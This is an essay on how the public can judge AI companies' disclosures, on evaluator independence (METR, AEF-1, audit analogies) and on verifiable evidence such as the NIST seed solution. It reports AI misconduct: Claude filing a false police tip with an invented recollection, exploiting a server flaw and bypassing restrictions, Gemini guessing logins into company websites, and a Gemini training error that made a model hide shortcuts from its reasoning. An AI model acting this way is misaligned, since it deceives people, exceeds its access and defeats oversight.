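These experiments measured which reply wins back trust, whether or not the reply deserves it. A guilty company could take the results as advice to lie. They give Ana a reason to put little weight on how convincing a denial sounds and to ask what evidence comes with it.

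### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

Two company reports from October 2026 illustrate candour about real failures. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude misbehaved on real websites. For example, it used a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that cost money.

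Claude had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description", though the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

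The tip did little damage, because the website marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. They would have found it very hard to trace to Anthropic, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out, so the disclosure is good evidence of honesty.

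The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days. According to the police, it notified them nine days later, and it published its report two days after that. Most of the delay was a failure to notice the tip, which reflects badly on Anthropic's monitoring but isn't evidence of a cover-up. The nine days are harder to judge. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review, but it could have warned them before finishing.

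Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasised that the police had heard nothing for months. This is true, but readers could easily conclude from it that Anthropic had known all along. Companies can make this misunderstanding less likely by giving the date they discovered a problem as prominently as the date it happened.

Anthropic also left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic had told the police it planned to publish its report that Friday. Anthropic's reasons for withholding names were sensible, but without the names readers could not check its judgement that the cases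 had "minimal real-world impact". The police, the one organisation readers could identify, disagreed with the report's tone and told the BBC that finding no breach of their systems did not diminish the seriousness of what had happened.

Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce, who used to run the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it encouraging that Anthropic had come forward and said the incidents underscored the need for independent verification. Transluce does that kind of work, so he has an interest in saying so. Still, his reaction combines approval of the disclosure with more concern about the technology, which is consistent with the vaccine experiments.

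Google's admission, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), was more technical and concerned a mistake in a training run. Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what a model is doing. Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who relied on its reasoning would have thought it had improved more than it had.

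Google could have kept this secret, because only people inside the company could have revealed it. But admitting it risked fairly little. The error hurt nobody outside the company, and Google presented it as an example of why it normally doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Admitting a failure that made its usual practice look bad would have been stronger evidence of Google's honesty.

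Google was less forthcoming about an incident in May, when Gemini guessed login details and got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays a report by The Verge.

Anthropic also made a late discovery, finding a fourth break-in by Claude after it had reported three on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained the fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

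| Incident | When the public learned of it | Who else could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to police, July (Anthropic) | 9 October | Almost nobody, since the tip was anonymous and marked as spam |
| Fourth break-in, January (Anthropic) | 9 September | The affected organisation, or METR once it had the transcripts |
| Access to three companies' websites, May (Google) | September | The Wall Street Journal, which already knew |
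| Error in a training run (Google) | 13 October | Google's own staff |

The fourth break-in shows why it is hard to decide when to disclose bad news. Anthropic says it used a faster search because it wanted to disclose the first three quickly, and its first report was incomplete as a result. To someone like Ben, a company that keeps adding incidents looks as if it is admitting only what it has to. A company that waits until it has checked everything will face the complaint that the Philadelphia police made. Publishing early seems better, as long as the company says in its first report what it hasn't yet searched.

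### Telling people first

A company's reputation for honesty depends heavily on who reveals a failure. In a hypothetical example, Ana thinks a developer is equally likely to be open or secretive. Both kinds of company average one serious incident every two years and never have more than one in a year. Open companies report 80% of their incidents, and secretive ones report 20%. Journalists occasionally expose a hidden incident, but too rarely to affect the figures for a year in which no incident becomes public.

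| What Ana hears this year | Chance that there was an incident | Chance that the company is open |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 100% | 80% |
| A journalist exposes an incident the company hid | 100% | 20% |
| Nobody reports anything | 33% | 40% |

The first two rows could describe the same incident, but Ana's belief that the company is open rises from 50% to 80% if the company reports it and falls to 20% if a journalist reports it. The company's report also makes its later silence more reassuring. If she hears nothing the following year, she should think there is a 24% chance of a hidden incident, compared with 33% if her belief had stayed at 50%.

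A secretive company could try to gain the same trust by reporting trivial incidents and hiding serious ones. If secretive companies report trivial incidents as often as open ones do, Ana can't use such a report to tell which kind of company she is dealing with. So Ben has some reason to suspect that companies publish embarrassing results to make the rest look honest. His mistake is to treat every admission this way, including those a secretive company would have been very unlikely to make.

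In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found experimentally that people considered an organisation more credible if it broke the news of its own crisis than if someone else did. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work. Those who admitted using it were trusted less than those who didn't mention it, but more than those exposed by a third party, which suggests that hiding AI use protects trust only if nobody finds out.

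Admitting to using AI at work is much less serious than admitting to losing control of a model, so the penalty may differ in size. Zhao and colleagues found no link between AI's perceived transparency and conspiracy belief, but that finding can't settle the question either because it wasn't about companies' openness.

### When trust and acceptance part

People can trust a message more and still be less willing to do what its author wants. The Communication Initiative describes two randomised trials from *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022). The trials compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which gave both risks and benefits and disclosed uncertainties. In the first, 2,928 British adults read about Covid-19 vaccines, and the second was about nuclear power.

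People found the balanced message about vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and were equally willing to get vaccinated after reading either. They found the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive message were more likely to vote for new power plants. In both trials, balance increased trust most clearly among people who started out neutral or opposed. Much of the public that AI companies address probably resembles this group.

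A laboratory that reports a serious failure should therefore expect to lose some support for its product quickly. Some customers will leave, and politicians will have a new argument for restrictions. The gain in trust will probably be smaller and slower, and it may be limited to people who follow the company closely enough to notice that it came forward. Candour about one failure also doesn't make up for another. Reporting the Philadelphia tip was evidence that Anthropic is honest about its mistakes, but it didn't restore the promise to pause that the company dropped in February.

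Lower acceptance is sometimes a good outcome. If a company admits that its AI agents submit forms they shouldn't, and a hospital then decides not to give them access to its patient records, the hospital has made a better decision because the company was honest. But if health authorities frighten people away from a good vaccine, some of those people will fall ill.

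## Whether evaluators can be independent enough to be believed

A company that reports its own failures gives people some reason to think it is honest, but someone outside the company still has to check whether it left anything out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei suggested METR for this job. Within days, critics listed METR's ties to Anthropic. Some argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it, and others argued that the two were part of the same scheme.

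### The case against METR

The most careful of these criticisms, by Gyges, starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a firm would normally have to stay off its audit, and Gyges thinks that under such rules METR would probably have to withdraw from checking Anthropic.

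METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Gyges estimates that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator can't test Claude without running it, so it's hard to object to some free use. But METR also uses tokens for its own research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classify evaluators that rely on a provider's credits as having only partial control of their resources, because the provider can withdraw the credits. They studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and the joint tests run by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, models or money needed to run them had partial independence at most.

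The links through donors are more complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient had financed. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

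METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. A team of that size can study one question well but is too small to monitor a whole company.

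Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies.

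A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers only part of the concern, because a conflict would have begun when OpenAI first approached him about joining.

METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. The donors it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. The rule doesn't cover shareholders, so an outside investor in Anthropic can still donate.

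Gyges also blames METR for letting Amodei compare it to a bank supervisor. METR had rejected a similar description before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The statement is to METR's credit, but it doesn't correct what Amodei wrote in September.

These ties give Ana good reason to discount METR's opinion of Anthropic, but they don't show that any particular finding was wrong. The discount should be largest on questions of judgement, where a sympathetic evaluator could lean towards the company without noticing. Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's suggestion a malicious lie, since people often sincerely believe that organisations run by their friends are independent.

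### From shared donors to a single scheme

In a post on X on 14 September, Bass (2026) used many of the same facts to reach a much larger conclusion. He said he had audited Anthropic's finances and found a "regulatory capture machine" that nobody could switch off. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and pays for most of an "Anthropic Network", which includes METR and the Tarbell Center, a supporter of journalism about AI. He argued that the journalists frighten the public, that this fear creates demand for evaluators, and that gains in Anthropic's share price fund both groups. He called on Congress to investigate.

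| Step in the argument | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| METR's past and indirect donors include investors in Anthropic | Good: grants through the Alignment Research Center and RAND |
| METR would lose income if Anthropic collapsed | Some, but METR names many other donors |
| METR softens its findings to protect that income | None beyond the motive |
| Donors or Anthropic tell METR what to find | None |
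| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | None, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies |

The evidence supports the first two rows but not the rows after them. A motive to go easy on Anthropic is a reason to check METR's work, but it doesn't show that METR went easy. The last row is also wrong to equate a company with its shareholders. If an Apple shareholder donates to a hospital, that doesn't put the hospital's doctors on Apple's payroll. An email from a donor asking for a gentler report would support the larger claim, as would a donor cancelling a grant after a harsh report.

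Bass also treats Jacob Coxon as a product of the network, although Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. If praise of Anthropic and attacks on it both count as the network's work, the theory cannot be disproved.

METR's record is evidence against the suspicion that it approves whatever Anthropic writes. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that argument and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim.

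METR's November finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before is weaker evidence of independence. The finding alarms people who worry about AI, but it may have delighted investors, and Anthropic was two weeks away from selling shares to the public. Comparing METR's reviews of different companies would be a better test. If METR were protecting its donors' shares, it should treat Anthropic more gently than it treats OpenAI for similar conduct.

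### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among its other founding members. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR helped to write AEF-1, so some of the organisations assessed against the standard also wrote it.

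Adan and colleagues summarise what AEF-1 requires. The evaluator must be able to put open-ended questions to the model and, ideally, study its internal workings. It needs enough computing power and time to explore, and it must decide for itself what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Other clauses bar the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

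On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), it asks companies to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and to let them say publicly where they disagree. Under these conditions, no AI company would own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment would depend on what the evaluator finds. Evaluators would also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if they embarrass the company. More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has long been sceptical of claims that AI threatens human survival.

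Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members meet their own first condition. He mapped the ties between its twelve members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, another group in this circle, advised OpenAI in 2017 and later worked for one of the charities. Such overlaps matter because a second approval from the same suspected network adds little credibility.

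Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity built on oil money paid for the groups that inspected BP and Shell. His argument is about whether evaluators appear independent, so he doesn't need to show that anyone distorted a result. He borrows his test from METR's own policy, under which staff imagine publishing every detail of a conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. The test is good, but METR applies it to itself, and a panel of actual outsiders could do so instead.

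### Testing the alleged loopholes

After people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied with a list of its gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, starting with employment. AEF-1's checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but it has no question about someone who left the company last month, recently consulted for it, or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

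METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that this gap is real. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which seems to cover a job offer even though the checklist doesn't ask about one. The secrecy he fears therefore didn't occur in this case, but the evaluator still had a conflict of interest while helping to assess a possible future employer. Taking that person off the assessment would have been better than disclosing the talks.

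The general clause worked less well in another of his examples. A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

He also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. The quoted clause supports him, since it mentions only "the system provider". Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's investment would in any case give Goodfire a reason to be too hard on OpenAI, whereas most critics worry about assessors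 being too lenient.

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and about donors who own stakes in AI companies. A broad reading of the duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover these, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. The Forum could fix this by adding a few questions to the checklist.

His objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes a company will invite it back has a reason to be lenient now, and disclosing this changes nothing, because every embedded evaluator is in the same position. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, yet METR can't do its work at Anthropic without Anthropic's permission. To remove that pressure, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator.

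### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested what happens when companies lose the power to choose their auditors. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 of the factories.

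About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

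The researchers also had independent teams measure pollution at factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would pass.

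Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest average change that came mostly from the worst polluters. The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the factories got all of them together.

The auditors filed false reports under the old system because of how they were paid, and many of them worked under both systems. That is encouraging for AI, since it suggests that honest reports don't require unusually virtuous evaluators. But a false report about an AI model would be harder to expose with a re-check. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the dust from a chimney, while two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. Random assignment also doesn't correct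 for beliefs that all the available evaluators share.

### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's delegates

Supporters of embedded evaluation often point to nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They work there every day and have a legal right to immediate access. The plants' owners pay for the NRC through fees but can't choose or remove inspectors. The NRC also moves inspectors to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

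Aircraft certification had moved in the other direction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of approving Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees. They knew the planes far better than the FAA's staff did, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In 2018 and 2019, two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did this approval work had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

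| Who checks | Who chooses them | Who pays them | Can the company remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | The factory | Yes |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random draw | Central pool | No |
| Nuclear resident inspector | The NRC | The NRC, from fees on plants | No |
| FAA delegate at Boeing | Boeing, with FAA oversight | Boeing | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, plus free tokens from Anthropic | Yes |

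METR's evaluators don't depend on Anthropic for their pay and careers the way a Boeing engineer depended on Boeing, but in the other two respects their position is closer to the engineer's than to a nuclear inspector's.

Legal independence isn't enough either, because a regulator that nobody can dismiss may still put a company's finances ahead of a safety check. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors on site throughout. It had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the commission's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to save the company money.

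### Who should pay, choose and re-check

AI developers could pay their evaluators through a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one, with initial funding from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group. This would stop any one developer from rewarding a favourable report, but a sceptic could still say that the industry as a whole was paying its evaluators. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests two useful limits: no evaluator should depend on a single funder, and companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

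A fund would also help to settle a disagreement among the evaluators about whether to take the companies' money. METR turns it down and so depends on donors, which is how it came to have indirect links to Anthropic's investors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should get fair pay for their work, as in established industries.

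The money would be a small burden. A 0.1% levy on a company's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people, more than METR's entire staff. Stopping companies from withholding their contributions after a bad report would be harder, and would probably require a law.

Someone other than the developer could then assign the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own systems or choose the outsiders who do. Such a body could pick evaluators by lottery from those qualified to assess each risk. In some areas only two or three organisations may qualify, so a lottery would make less difference than it did in Gujarat. Companies would also have to open their systems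 to people they hadn't picked, which would make leaks more likely. They could be allowed to reject an evaluator if they published their reason.

The body that assigns evaluators to companies would also need protection from political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House could influence which evaluator went to which company, people would have a new reason to doubt the results. Giving the body's directors fixed terms and assigning evaluators by a lottery held in public would help.

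AI evaluations would have to be re-checked more often than audits were in Gujarat. Each reading there had a one-in-five chance of being measured again, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. An AI evaluator may publish only one major report on a company in a year, and at the same rate that report would have an 80% chance of escaping a re-check. A second team should therefore re-check at least part of every major report, with the same access as the first. This would take up the developer's staff time and delay the findings, and repeating everything would cost nearly as much as another evaluation. The team could save time by redoing only the few judgements on which the conclusion depends.

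### Letting opposing critics choose

None of this would satisfy people who think that all AI evaluators come from one movement, because they would expect a lottery to pick someone from that movement too. Critics with opposing politics could each nominate an evaluator instead. One nomination might come from people who fear a catastrophe and another from people who consider such fears exaggerated, such as the accelerationists who signed the statement against Anthropic. Both evaluators would write down what would count as a serious problem before seeing the same evidence. If they then agreed, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to shared beliefs.

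Curi's article mentions that a former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in, and that Elon Musk proposed having American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. A rival has a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and steal ideas.

Evaluators nominated by opposing sides may disagree, and a split report would let each side cite its own nominee. They would also bring partisan motives into work that needs patience and technical skill. A split report could still be useful if it showed exactly where the evaluators disagreed. If both accepted the test results but disagreed about how well the monitoring worked, readers would learn more from that than from a single verdict whose author they distrusted.

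All these designs need experts without ties to the companies, and few such experts exist. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. They have a point, because someone who met a strict 48-month limit in December 2026 would have left their AI company around the time ChatGPT came out and missed almost everything an evaluator now has to understand.

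Medicine has a workable compromise. Bak-Coleman describes American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that let experts with ties to an interested company join a panel's discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could let a former Anthropic engineer explain how Claude's training works while colleagues without such ties wrote the conclusions. Those colleagues could come from fields such as cybersecurity, accounting or aviation safety, where people already know how to examine reluctant companies. They would need months to learn the technology, and until then they would depend on the engineer to tell them which questions to ask.

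## What developers can show instead of asking to be believed

An outside evaluator can reassure only people who trust the evaluator. For some claims, a company can instead publish evidence that anyone with the right skills can check, so it hardly matters who made the claim. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it explained a set of numbers that people had suspected the US government of rigging. Seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a much more important discovery in the same field and asked the public to take nearly all of it on trust.

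### The unexplained seeds

Much of the internet's encryption relies on elliptic curves, equations that make some calculations easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, recommended a set of curves, one of which, P-256, became especially common.

The equation for each curve contains a number, b, that a dishonest designer could choose to make the encryption weak. To guard against this, NIST's standard derived b from a starting number, the seed, using a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a desired output to a seed. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which never explained how it chose them. If the NSA secretly knew of a rare type of weak curve, it could have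 tried many seeds until one produced such a curve. That would have given it a backdoor, a hidden weakness that let it read messages everyone else thought were secure.

The suspicion was reasonable. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA did put a backdoor in another product, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST made a standard in 2006. Cook adds that doubts about the seeds held back adoption of the curves.

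The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds. He recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words, and nobody who searched for the sentence found it. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptography software, offered a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

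*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains that an internal version of Claude found the source of the seeds by ignoring the joke and guessing that they came from a random number generator common in the 1990s. Such a generator isn't truly random, because the same starting number always produces the same sequence, and a program can run it backwards. Claude ran it backwards from the seeds and got starting numbers that were all clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998. Solinas had apparently been honest but had misremembered.

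Anyone who can program can repeat the result for P-256. They set the generator's starting number to 871696354, the Unix timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and split the output into 20-byte blocks. The 1,842nd block is the seed that NIST published. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to check the claim before paying the bounty.

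Anthropic couldn't have forged the match, because NIST had published the seeds 26 years earlier. The match isn't a coincidence either. There are about 10<sup>48</sup> possible seeds, and taking the first 10,000 blocks from every second of 1997 and 1998 would generate fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> of them, so a seed picked at random would have less than one chance in 10<sup>36</sup> of being among those generated.

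Ben could still object that the NSA might have chosen the clock reading. Valsorda calculated that if the agency could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it had about a billion seeds to choose from. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness, which Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, would have required about a trillion times as many. A billion tries could still have found a fairly common weakness, but researchers who had studied these curves for 25 years would probably have noticed one.

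The generator produced 21 usable seeds in the runs that Valsorda reconstructed, and the NSA published only ten of them. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk of the program but found no explanation that fits. His estimate includes 16 choices for each second to allow for the skipped seeds.

The theory of a planted backdoor could also be tested. According to an explanation quoted in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023), a true conspiracist would be certain that nobody could find an innocent source for the seeds, so finding one would be a "devastating blow". Ana can now drop most of her suspicion without trusting the NSA, which has misled people about cryptography before, or Anthropic, which gained publicity for Claude.

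### A warning without the details

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages.

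Both could be true. The NSA was addressing people whose secrets must stay safe for decades, and it warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. An attack that is too expensive to use on ordinary bank customers today could still threaten those secrets. But the agencies didn't explain this to outsiders.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed part of the story. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had briefed the British agency, so someone who suspects the two of working together would not treat this as independent confirmation.

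Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

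They argued that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. They had reported the findings to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the details. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. There is a clear case for secrecy, because describing the method would help criminals and foreign governments before most organisations could replace their encryption.

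Anthropic's earlier conduct supports this explanation, because the company seems willing to publish its attacks when nobody can use them to do harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged the attack to be no practical danger.

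The companies also acted on their claims at some expense, moving up the date for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company that had invented the danger for publicity would have less reason to do that, though one that expected to replace its encryption anyway would lose little by doing it sooner.

Still, the public could check very little, and people reacted accordingly. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared in the days before the statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who felt the need to say that people didn't have to hoard food. A Russian report was headlined *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем* ("We know how to break the internet and bitcoin. But we won't tell you") (Antipov, 2026).

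Experts shared what clues they had. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed on X that it had been "briefed on something" but said it could not give all the details yet (posts collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main type of encryption on the web, were affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had told organisations to look for most elliptic curves but had not listed two larger ones or RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, though he cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

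If Valsorda is right, the curve that October's result had helped to clear is weak. That doesn't contradict the result, because rerunning the generator could show only that probably nobody had rigged the seed, not that the curve was secure. In October, Valsorda had gone further and recommended NIST's curves over a rival design, Curve25519. He now thinks the new attack affects both. Bernstein, who had publicly questioned the NSA's seeds, designed Curve25519, so a weakness shared by both designs wouldn't suggest that the NSA had tampered with its own.

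It does revive a different suspicion, that the NSA already knew about weaknesses that "have always existed". Soghoian (2026) asks whether it did in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, but only people with access to classified information can answer. He understands that the experts told the details are sworn to secrecy. He also relays a Reuters report from 6 December that the NSA has already shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings. There may be good security reasons for such rules, but they would leave the public even more dependent on an agency that many cryptographers distrust.

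### Sealing a finding until it is safe to publish

A company can prove that it had a document on a certain date without showing the document to anyone. It does this with a hash commitment, which means publishing a fingerprint of the document. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

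A company with a dangerous finding would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the finding down in full, including the method, the affected systems and the date.
2. It adds a long random number to the end of the text.
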